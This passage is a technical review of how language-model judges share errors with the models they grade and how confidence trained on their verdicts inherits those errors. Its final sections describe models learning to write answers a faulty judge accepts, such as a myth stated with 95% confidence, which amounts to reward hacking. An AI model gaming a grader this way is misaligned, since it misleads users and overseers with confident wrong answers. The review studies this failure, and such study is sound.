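Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each draws from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is that chance for two unrelated models that put the same average probability on the correct option as the models being compared, and spread the rest evenly over the other options. If both put 80% on the correct one of four options, expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.75 would then give a CAPA of 0.28.

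Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without reference answers. They calculated similarity and accuracy from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges accepted more answers from models similar to themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the share of answers accepted ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 51%.

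Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a more accurate judge will make fewer errors, but the answering model may share a larger fraction of them.

They did not test whether changing a model's similarity would change its scores, so they don't claim that similarity causes the higher scores. They also found that strong models trained on weaker models' labels gained more accuracy on tasks where the two models were less alike. The correlation between similarity and accuracy gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

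### What a lower correlation changes

How much harm does a given φ do? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, answer this for two models that judge the same list of false claims. The share of these claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If both error rates are 0.2, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16φ.

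One can also use it to work out what happens when the first model is the answering model and the second is the judge:

| Both error rates | φ | Both accept | Judge accepts, if the answering model does | Judge accepts, if the answering model doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% | 15% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 49% | 13% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% | 46% | 10% |

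At φ = 0.36, a judge that accepts 20% of false claims overall accepts about half of the false claims that the answering model also accepts. Correlated errors therefore make the judge more lenient on the false claims the model is most likely to put in an answer. The formula treats acceptance as yes or no, so it can't show how the judge's errors vary with graded confidence.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. φ averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% instead of 9.8%. These figures come from probes that read the models' activations, not from written verdicts. With a second kind of probe, φ was again lower for different-family pairs (0.35 instead of 0.42), but the share was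 slightly higher (8.9% instead of 8.4%). Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters a great deal, though family is a poor guide to making it.

This follows from the formula, in which lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes 1.6 points of shared error, whereas cutting both error rates from 20% to 15% removes 3 points. The comparison between written verdicts and probes shows the same pattern. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the written verdicts so that both methods called equally many claims true, 13.3% of false claims were accepted by both of two models' verdicts, and 9.1% by both of two probes. The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, even though their errors were no less correlated (φ was 0.28, against 0.25 for the verdicts).

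In these tests both models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's answers. There is good reason to expect this, because a model's wrong answers are its best attempts rather than a random sample of false claims. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 answering models with 15 judges, also reports that judges are less likely to reject wrong answers from stronger models. A strong model often reasons consistently from an early mistake, while a weak model is more likely to contradict itself.

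Measuring shared error normally takes labelled claims, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without them. They give both models two opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is false. Suppose they both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The check then proves a shared error rate of at least 6%. It detected 30% to 78% of shared errors when the models gave written verdicts, after adjustment for a general tendency to answer yes.

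The check can't catch the other 4, where at least one model doesn't contradict itself. Two models that accept "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and reject "cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" are each consistent, so they appear to agree on the truth. The check is weakest against firmly held misconceptions, which are the errors most likely to leave an answering model overconfident.

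### What unanimous judges prove

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether it is rare for many judges to make the same error, using nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had each chosen a label, and Kohli counted the most common one as correct. The judges' error rates were between 28% and 36%.

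The errors of two judges had an average φ of 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, which limits how much a panel can add to a single judge.

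All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they agreed. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. If a developer trained confidence only on unanimous verdicts, one label in eleven would still be wrong. An answering model that resembles the judges could probably predict many of those errors, and would therefore learn them.

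Using judges from different families helped little here too. Two judges from the same company had a φ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average φ from 0.391 to 0.456.

A similar correlation can do much less harm on another task. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, to check whether a product's description supported a stated attribute, such as its colour. The mean error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges carried only about as much information as 2.6 independent votes. Yet an expert who reviewed 100 unanimous verdicts found no errors, probably in part because the judges could see the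 relevant text. The expert reviewed only verdicts that matched the label the item was created with, which had already removed some errors, and finding none in 100 is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. Even so, how often unanimous judges are wrong depends on their individual error rates as well as on φ, as in the formula for shared error.

### Judges that are related to the answering model

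The judge and the judged model match most closely when a model judges its own answers, as in the version of LoVeC where a frozen copy rated the sentences. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied news summaries and found that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, a bias known as self-preference.

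However, a model that writes better summaries should prefer its own, so later experiments had to separate bias from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each judge with three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and uses their verdicts as a proxy for true quality. But if a judge and these three models all overrate the same answer, the comparison doesn't count it as bias.

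Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, also point out that a judge that got a question wrong may not be able to tell which of two answers is better, so it will sometimes pick its own by chance. They took cases where the judge's answer was the worse of two, replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model as a baseline, and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. On average, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference found in earlier experiments.

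Some judges still showed a bias. On open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B chose its own worse answer with a probability of 43.5%, 22.9 points higher than for other models' equally poor answers. On reading comprehension, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own worse answer with a probability of 30.0%, 6.5 points lower than for the others. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when judges didn't know who had made a selection. Judges scored a selection higher when told it was their own and lower when told it was someone else's, whether or not this was true. Hiding authorship is therefore an easy precaution.

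A judge may accept a wrong answer because it wrote the answer itself or because it can't solve the problem. The reason makes little difference to trained confidence, since both errors raise m, the approval probability. Roytburg and colleagues' baseline removes the second kind of error from the measure of self-preference, but both kinds remain in the verdicts a developer trains on.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model accepts its own wrong answers when it sees one answer at a time. Six open-weight models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a judge would accept a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher if the answer was its own, after adjusting for how readily each judge accepts answers and how convincing each model's wrong answers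 are. A judge that accepts 50% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

This probably isn't favouritism, since the judges didn't know who wrote the answers. When Jin and colleagues asked a model to answer again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. A model that misreads an image once tends to misread it again when checking. The frozen copy in LoVeC could read search results, which should expose some of its mistakes, but the medical judges had nothing comparable. The models also had only eight billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

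A judge can also be related to a model through the model's training data, because developers often train a model on a stronger model's answers and then use the stronger model as the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Mistral-7B on 30,000 answers from either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had both GPT-4o and Gemini compare the copies' answers. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student (the copy trained on its answers) exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o's student wins 62% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and 38% when Gemini is, the average is 50% and the score is 12/50, or 24%.

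| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| They are the same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% |
| They belong to the same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| They belong to the same family but a different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The decline is steep, but all four figures involve GPT and Gemini models and small Mistral students. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1%, even though each judge had written its own student's training data. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, so it should affect yes-or-no verdicts on facts less than scores for open-ended writing, such as a reward model's.

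Much of the leakage came from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A student trained this way probably uses the same style in most of its answers, so the bias would tend to raise its confidence overall. That would hurt its calibration more than its ranking of good and bad answers.

### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

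Some of the overlap may be due to the questions. Any two models are likely to fail on the hardest ones, and both will appear to fail where the answer key is wrong.

To test the effect of difficulty, Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three levels by how much people disagreed about them. Kohli then simulated judges that had the real judges' error patterns at each level but erred independently. A majority vote of the simulated judges was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real ones. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three. Goel and colleagues also found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. But what is hard for people isn't always hard for a model, so Kohli's levels may miss some of the difficulty the judges shared.

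Difficulty also matters less for confidence than a high φ suggests. Suppose both models guess at random among four options. A judge that compares the answer with its own guess accepts it 25% of the time, and the answer is correct 25% of the time. The trained confidence is therefore accurate, even though both models do badly on the same questions. The harm comes when both models tend to pick the same wrong option, which is what Kim and colleagues measured. They found 60% agreement where guessing would give 33%, and shared ignorance alone can't explain that difference.

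Faulty answer keys are a more serious objection, particularly for accurate models. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and two models both answer those questions correctly but each miss 5% of the other questions independently. Both are marked wrong on every question with a faulty key, so their φ is 0.49 even though their real errors are independent. If they each miss 30% of the other questions, φ is only 0.10. This could explain part of the rise in similarity with accuracy that both Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found. As models become more accurate, a larger share of their apparent errors are correct answers marked wrong, and the models agree on those.

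Wrong labels are less likely to explain Kohli's result. With error rates of about 32%, roughly 16% of the labels would have to be wrong to produce a φ of 0.391. That is conceivable for sentence pairs on which people disagree. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

Gorbett and colleagues have better evidence that models share errors where the labels are sound. One of their datasets consists of simple statements with almost no labelling errors, and on it φ was 0.28 for written verdicts and 0.36 for probes. On TruthfulQA, the dataset they consider noisiest, φ was only 0.24 for written verdicts and 0.19 for probes.

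It can still be hard to say what counts as an error. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, but two of the six had to be excluded. For one of the other four, the models all gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. The models shared a convention, but a lenient marker might have accepted their answer. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise couldn't tell how much the judges' repeated errors came from shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

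### Are the shared mistakes confident ones?

A shared mistake does the most harm when the answering model is confident in it. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) studied this by asking GPT-4.1 and three Claude models the same 46 science questions many times. Ding measured a model's confidence as the share of its samples that gave its most common answer.

| Claude model | Questions that it and GPT-4.1 both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
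|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

On the wrong answers they shared, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in about 85% of its samples and the Claude models in about 78%, so these were clearly not wild guesses. But GPT-4.1 repeated itself in 89% of samples across all questions, so it was about as confident in the shared mistakes as in its other answers, and its confidence gave almost no warning of them. The counts are small, the result for Opus could be due to chance, and some of the answer keys may be wrong.

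If a judge and an answering model find the same wrong answers plausible, the judge would tend to accept the ones the answering model is most confident in. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model rated wrong answers that it hadn't written. Its average confidence that they were correct was 0.31 for the most plausible ones, 0.12 for easier ones and 0.06 for unrelated ones. Santilli and colleagues expect the same bias toward confident errors when one model is both the judge and the source of the confidence, though they note that judges' errors were fairly rare in their data.

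Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, had people mark short factual answers from four small models, compared these labels with the verdicts of automatic judges, and plotted the answering model's confidence wherever a judge was wrong. Judges with similar overall accuracy made their errors at different levels of the answering model's confidence. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers to trivia questions, it had given most of the wrong answers it accepted a high probability, adjusted for length. This is the harmful pattern in the third row of the opening table.

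Their other results suggest that the pattern isn't universal. For each of 12 combinations of model and question set, they found the confidence measure that best separated the answers people labeled correct from those people labeled wrong. When the more accurate automatic judges supplied the labels instead, that measure's AUROC fell in eight of the 12. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the AUROC of the best measure, stated confidence, fell from 0.92 to an average of 0.81. If the judges had mainly accepted confident wrong answers and rejected doubtful correct ones, the AUROC would have stayed the same or risen. But the more accurate judges included both language models and programs that count shared words, and the averages don't separate the two.

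With about 100 questions per combination, a good judge accepts only a handful of wrong answers, too few to measure how its errors vary with confidence. A developer could do better by hand-checking answers given with high confidence and counting how many of the wrong ones the judge accepts. If the judge accepts about 30% of them, estimating that rate to within 10 points takes about 80 confident wrong answers. If one confident answer in ten is wrong, someone has to check about 800 to find that many.

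## Do confidence estimates take on the errors of their labels?

In theory, a model trained on a judge's verdicts learns whatever part of the judge's errors it can predict. A direct test would keep the answers fixed, change only the labels used to fit the confidence estimates, and check those estimates against careful human labels. Feng and colleagues came closest, but their faulty grader was exact match rather than a language model, and they adjusted the confidence afterwards instead of training the model.

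### Confidence fitted to a string match

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed Qwen3-8B answered questions from NQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, then stated the probability that each answer was correct. Feng and colleagues compared this raw confidence with other rules for assigning confidence. The simplest rule gives every answer the same confidence. The others are calibration maps, which adjust confidences to fit a set of labels better. A Platt map is an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters, and an isotonic map is a step function that never decreases.

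They fitted these rules to exact-match labels on 107 questions. They then used exact-match labels on 48 more questions to pick the rule with the lowest Brier score for each of the six combinations of model and collection, which was a map in four cases and the constant in two. They fixed every choice before having people label the answers to another 90 questions. Of these 180 answers, 141 were clearly correct or incorrect, and nearly all the rest were abstentions.

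Scored against exact-match labels, the chosen rules were 0.239 Brier points better than raw confidence on the 141 answers. Scored against human labels, they were 0.103 points worse (0.220 versus 0.117, 95% interval for the difference 0.033 to 0.166). The rules had learned to predict exact match, and they did so well on new answers, so overfitting to a small sample can't explain the result.

The effect is about as large as the error rates imply. Exact match accepted none of the wrong answers and rejected 42% of the correct ones, so a = 0, r = 0.42 and m = 0.58p. If the errors were spread evenly, the best rule for these labels would give 58% confidence to an answer that is certainly correct. Overall, 82% of the answers were correct, but exact match accepted only 48%.

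A user would experience this as excessive caution. Suppose a system gives an answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Switching from raw confidence to the chosen rules then has these effects:

| Threshold | Change in correct answers given, per 100 | Change in wrong answers given, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −28.4 | −2.8 |
| 0.8 | −57.4 | −7.8 |
| 0.9 | −56.7 | −7.8 |

A threshold of 0.8 makes sense if one wrong answer does as much harm as four correct ones do good. Avoiding 7.8 wrong answers is then worth about 31 correct ones, far fewer than the 57.4 lost. At 0.9, where a wrong answer counts nine times as much as a correct one, the wrong answers avoided outweigh the correct ones lost, but this result depends on 19 answers whose raw confidence was exactly 0.9.

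Lowering the threshold doesn't fully fix the problem. When Feng and colleagues set the thresholds so that the chosen rules gave at least as many answers as raw confidence did, the rules gave 17 wrong answers, compared with 11 for raw confidence. One reason is that with a constant, either all of a group's answers pass the threshold or none do.

The damage also varied between collections. The chosen rule for DeepSeek's answers was the constant on both TriviaQA and NQ. On TriviaQA its Brier score was 0.004, better than the 0.041 for raw confidence. A score that low is possible only if all 25 answers were correct and the constant was about 0.94. On NQ its score was 0.302, worse than the 0.083 for raw confidence, and implies a constant of roughly 0.4. The model and the string match were the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from how completely the reference lists covered the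 ways of phrasing an answer. These groups are small, though, and of the six, only DeepSeek on NQ had an interval that excluded zero.

The effect was weaker in a second study with 255 new questions. This time Feng and colleagues chose one rule for all the answers, which was the isotonic map when they used exact-match labels. On 144 test answers, the map did better than raw confidence by 0.121 under exact-match labels, but raw confidence did better by 0.017 under human labels. The interval for the human-label difference runs from −0.031 to 0.060, so the replication is inconclusive. Counting the 32 abstentions as failures raises that difference to 0.051 and moves the interval above zero.

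Training on flawed labels can still improve confidence estimates overall. In a third test, Qwen3-8B rated 998 answers that other systems had written, and Feng and colleagues fitted maps to labels that recorded agreement with reference lists. About one label in six was wrong, but the Platt map still improved the Brier score under human labels from about 0.25 for raw confidence to 0.208. Qwen's raw ratings left much room for improvement because they were mostly 0 or 1 and didn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well (AUROC 0.72). In the first study, raw confidence was already better than anything a map could learn from the string-match labels.

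These tests show that confidence fitted to faulty labels can be worse than unadjusted confidence. None of them included maps fitted to human labels, so they don't show how much better the same maps would have been with correct labels.

### How one wrong label shifts the comparison

The reversal follows from a short identity. As before, write the label as c + e, where c is the correct label and e is −1 for a false rejection and 1 for a false acceptance. Using c + e instead of c changes the Brier penalty at confidence q by

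(q − c − e)² − (q − c)² = −2qe + 2ce + e²

Only the first term on the right contains q. When two rules, A and B, are compared on the same answers, the other terms cancel. The label errors therefore change the difference between A's Brier score and B's by

−(2/N) Σ (q_A − q_B) e

where a negative result favours A. Each error counts in proportion to the gap between the two confidences on that answer, and an error on an answer where the rules agree has no effect.

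For one correct answer in the first study, the isotonic map gave 0.72 and raw confidence gave 1.00. Exact match marked the answer wrong, so the answer's contribution is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, in favour of the map. This matches the change in the map's penalty relative to that of raw confidence, from 0.08 higher with the correct label to 0.48 lower with the exact-match label.

Exact match wrongly rejected 48 of the 141 answers, which moved the comparison by 0.239 + 0.103 = 0.342 in total. By the identity, the chosen rules must have given those 48 correct answers an average of 50 points less confidence than the models had stated.

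Every error was a false rejection, so each one favoured whichever rule was less confident. A grader with the same number of errors in both directions, or with errors on answers where the rules agreed, might not have changed the choice. The same arithmetic applies to training a model's weights, because training in effect keeps comparing the current confidence with slightly higher and lower values, and a false rejection always favours the lower value.

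### What happened when language models did the grading

Feng and colleagues also had language models grade the answers and used the scores to choose between the rules. The maps themselves still came from reference-based labels, so this tests whether a judge picks the right rule but doesn't show what a rule fitted to the judge's verdicts would learn.

The table shows the rule chosen with each of two string-based graders and three judges given only the references. The numbers in brackets show how many Brier points worse that rule was than the best one, measured against human labels.

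| Grader | First study (193 answers) | Second study (144 answers) | Third test (998 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | isotonic map (0.075) | isotonic map (0.017) | constant (0.042) |
| Word overlap | isotonic map (0.075) | Platt map (0.015) | constant (0.042) |
| Each of the three judges | raw confidence (0) | isotonic map (0.017) | isotonic map (0.002) |
| Human labels | raw confidence | raw confidence | Platt map |

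The model judges' verdicts avoided the large reversal seen in the first study. Model judges can match paraphrases, which removes many of exact match's errors. In the second study, their verdicts led to the same choice as exact match, but the rules were so close in quality that this did little harm.

Gaps in the references are the likely cause. On the 134 answers from the second study that every grader scored, raw confidence came out ahead of each of the other three rules under human labels, by 0.020 to 0.026. Under exact match, it came out behind all three. Judges given only the references corrected none of these reversals, while judges also given short fact sheets corrected all three. An AI assistant had compiled the fact sheets from public sources, and nobody checked them by hand. On a set of 624 answers, a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts from the references made 66 false rejections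 and five false acceptances, mostly where the reference lists were incomplete. Exact match also made mostly false rejections, though the number of errors differed.

It also mattered which answers a judge got wrong. One judge, DeepSeek with a five-point scale, picked the wrong rule for Qwen's TriviaQA answers in every run. Feng and colleagues then shuffled its scores among answers with the same human label, which kept its error rates the same but moved the errors to different answers. The shuffled scores picked the wrong rule in only 8.2% of the shuffles. The group is small, but this is fairly direct evidence that a judge's error rates alone don't determine the harm.

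The judge's errors also depended on the form of its verdict. Feng and colleagues checked, for 48 combinations of two rules and a group of answers, whether the judge's average error ran in the opposite direction to the human preference. With the five-point scale, it did in 29 combinations when DeepSeek was the judge and 21 when MiniMax M3.1 Flash was. When the judge only named a type of error and a fixed table supplied the score, it did in four combinations for either model. Many of the combinations share answers, so they aren't 48 separate tests.

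### Self-knowledge or a general pattern?

A calibration map takes only a single number as input, so it can learn that a grader is strict overall but not which kinds of answers the grader tends to reject. A trained language model takes in the whole question and answer. From correctness labels, it could learn something about itself, such as whether it recalled a fact or guessed, or a general pattern in questions and answers that any model could learn.

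Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this by training models to predict one another's correctness. They collected written responses to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and labelled each as correct or not. They then fine-tuned a model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a response was right, and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence.

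When the predictor saw only the question, Llama-3.1-8B predicted its own success with 69.35% accuracy and Qwen2.5-7B predicted Llama's with 69.0%. When the predictor also saw the response, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did, probably because Qwen answers more of the questions correctly. Without any training, Qwen3-8B was the best of five predictors for every model. For example, it judged Gemma-3-4B's answers with an AUROC of 0.82, while Gemma judged its own with 0.59.

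Training on other models' answers as well as its own improved a model's predictions about itself. Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.835 on its own answers when trained only on its own labelled answers, and 0.867 when Xiao and colleagues trained it on the answers of eight models, including its own. The combined version also beat a specialised one on Phi-3-mini (0.876 against 0.853), although it hadn't been trained on that model's answers.

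Much of the useful information was in the text of the response. Predictions about Llama-3.1-8B were 70.4% accurate from the question alone, 74.5% with the chosen option added and 79.2% with the full response. Xiao and colleagues attribute the last gain to how the answer is phrased and elaborated. But responses to mathematics questions often include the working, so some of that gain may come from seeing whether the reasoning is sound.

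Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide real self-knowledge. Two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions (about 80% of the time on factual ones), so one model's chance of answering correctly can be used to predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on the activations that models produce while reading a question, then tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations beat probes on another model's, closing about 5% of the gap between the other probes' AUROC and a perfect score, but on mathematics they had no advantage.

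A model probably has some self-knowledge, but other models also seem able to learn most of what correctness labels teach it. This makes it more plausible that confidence estimates can take on a judge's errors, because the judge also reacts to the text of the question and answer. Self-knowledge wouldn't prevent this, since even a model that can tell it is guessing scores best in training by predicting the judge's verdict.

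*Generalized Correctness Models* can't show how far confidence estimates take on the errors of their labels, because of how its own labels were made. On MMLU and TriviaQA, a judge model given the true answers decided whether each response was correct. Xiao and colleagues thank someone for helping to validate the judge's accuracy, but they don't name the judge or give its error rate, and one of their prompts describes the labels as human. The judge was probably accurate on multiple-choice questions, where it only had to match an option. It may have made more errors on TriviaQA, where the references can omit a correct answer, and any such errors would also be in the test labels, which were made in the same way. The combined model also did better than specialised ones on Spider, a set of database queries graded by exact match. Exact match can reject a valid query that is written differently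 from the reference, so the models may have partly learned how the check behaves.

Transfer between datasets hints at where a judge's errors would appear. When Xiao and colleagues trained the combined model on MMLU and tested it on Llama's TriviaQA answers, it ranked them as well as a model trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.896 and 0.895). But its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the model trained on TriviaQA, and recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced this to 0.031. The ranking carried over, but the overall level of confidence had to be learned from the new labels. A judge's general leniency or strictness would affect that level directly.

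### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model's confidence on the same answers twice, once with a judge's labels and once with human labels. Two papers cover parts of this comparison. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) trains a separate model's confidence on verdicts from a judge, Prometheus, which sees the target answers. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) also uses labels from a language model, and compares several graders with people. GPT-4's estimate of overall accuracy was closest to the human estimate, and the estimate from substring matching was furthest from it. But false acceptances and false rejections cancel out in such an estimate, so a close match doesn't show that the individual labels were right.

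Researchers who train detectors of false statements know about this risk. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) notes that a probe could learn the judge's quirks instead of factual error. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues scored their probes against labels from two different models, but changing the test labels doesn't show what a probe would have learned if it had been trained on different ones.

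A controlled experiment would start with one model and one fixed set of its answers. People would label every answer carefully, and a judge without references would label the same answers. The researchers would then train three copies of the model to state confidence:

- one on the human labels
- one on the judge's labels
- one on human labels with random errors added at the judge's overall rates of false acceptance and false rejection

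The third copy separates two kinds of inheritance. Take the earlier judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 60% of wrong ones if they are fluent but 10% if they are plain. Suppose half the answers are fluent, with a 40% chance of being correct, and half are plain, with a 60% chance. The judge's overall false acceptance rate is then 40%, and fully trained copies would state:

| Training labels | Confidence in fluent answers (40% correct) | Confidence in plain answers (60% correct) |
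|---|---|---|
| Human | 40% | 60% |
| Human with random errors | 60% | 70% |
| Judge | 72% | 58% |

The second and third copies both have an average confidence of 65%, so the average alone would show only that the judge is lenient. The reversed order in the last row would show that the model had learned the judge's bias toward fluent answers. If the copy trained on the judge's labels matched the first row instead, it would not have taken on the judge's errors.

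The test would use new answers with human labels. Wrong answers are the most informative, and researchers would divide them into those the judge accepts and those it rejects. For each answer, they would measure how far the judge-trained copy's confidence exceeds the human-trained copy's. If the judge-trained copy has learned the judge's specific errors, this excess should be larger on the answers the judge accepts than on those it rejects. The difference between the two groups should also be larger than it is for the copy trained with random errors.

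The copies have to be trained with identical settings, because settings alone can cause miscalibration. When Xiao and colleagues reduced the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) from 16 to 1 and kept the same labels, calibration error rose from 0.025 to 0.146. Training each copy several times would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

The experiment would take a moderate amount of labelling work. ConfTuner needed 2,000 training answers, and another 1,000 could serve as the test. If 40% of the test answers are wrong and the judge accepts 30% of those, the test would compare 120 wrongly accepted answers with 280 rightly rejected ones. If the excess has a standard deviation of 25 points across answers, the test would measure the difference between the groups to within about 5 points. The two annotators who labelled 400 short answers for Feng and colleagues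 reported 670 and 415 minutes of work. At that rate, the two would need about 136 hours in total to label 3,000 answers, plus time to settle disagreements. Long answers in specialist fields, where developers rely on judges most, would take much longer.

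## What happens when the model can also change its answers to suit the judge?

The answers have been fixed so far, which means a judge's errors could distort only the confidence attached to them. RLCR and several newer methods train the answer and the confidence together, so a model can earn more reward either by predicting the verdict better or by writing answers that the judge is more likely to accept.

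### The best answer is the one most likely to pass

RLCR's reward is the verdict minus the Brier penalty. If a judge accepts the answer with probability m, a model that states q can expect

m − [(q − m)² + m(1 − m)] = m² − (q − m)²

The best confidence is q = m, which gives an expected reward of m². The probability p that the answer is correct doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose the model can give either of two answers to the question about cracking your knuckles, and the judge tends to accept the myth:

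| Answer | p | m | Best expected reward with the judge | Best expected reward with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It causes arthritis | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| It does nothing in particular | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

Training favours the first answer and attaches 95% confidence to it, although it has a 10% chance of being correct.

The calibration penalty can't prevent this, because it compares the confidence with the verdict. It would help only if the model kept stating p. If the model stated 10% for the first answer and 90% for the second, the expected rewards would be 0.18 and 0.45, which favors the second. But the same training moves the confidence towards m. The models that Wang and colleagues examined also started out highly confident in almost everything. With 95% confidence in both answers, the expected rewards are 0.90 and 0.43, which favors the first.

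This problem arises only if the judge favours some answers for reasons other than correctness, as the earlier judge did with fluent answers. A judge with constant error rates leaves the ranking of answers intact as long as a + r is below 1. The earlier judge's fluent answers had p = 0.4 and m = 0.72, and its plain ones had p = 0.6 and m = 0.58. Suppose the model could answer any question in either style. If it uses each style half the time, it is right 50% of the time and its trained confidence averages 65%. The fluent style has the higher expected reward (0.52 instead of 0.34), so training pushes the model towards using it every time. Accuracy then falls to 40% and confidence rises to 72%. Overconfidence more than doubles, from 15 points to 32, although the judge treats each style as before.

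Rewarding Doubt and ConfTuner train only the confidence, so neither gives the model an incentive to change its answers. But if a developer used the same judge to train the answers beforehand, those answers may already suit the judge.

### Training on faulty verdicts

Many experiments have trained models with faulty graders (this literature calls graders "verifiers"). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grader errors. The training studies measured whether answers became more accurate, not whether stated confidence was calibrated. Nearly all of them (44 of 46) used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

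Because m² rises with m, the same answer has the highest expected reward under RLCR and under an ordinary reward for passing. These experiments therefore still indicate which answers RLCR would favour, though perhaps not how fast the model would move towards them. If a model predicts its judge perfectly, its average confidence equals the share of its answers that the judge accepts. Where a study reports both this share and the true accuracy, subtracting the accuracy from the share gives the average overconfidence to expect.

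Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. Errors mostly just slow learning if they are random, with a chance that depends only on whether the answer is correct. If the grader accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate r, a correct answer earns 1 − a − r more than a wrong one on average. The training signal shrinks by that factor but still favors correct answers. In one experiment they cite, a Qwen model rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. However, a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

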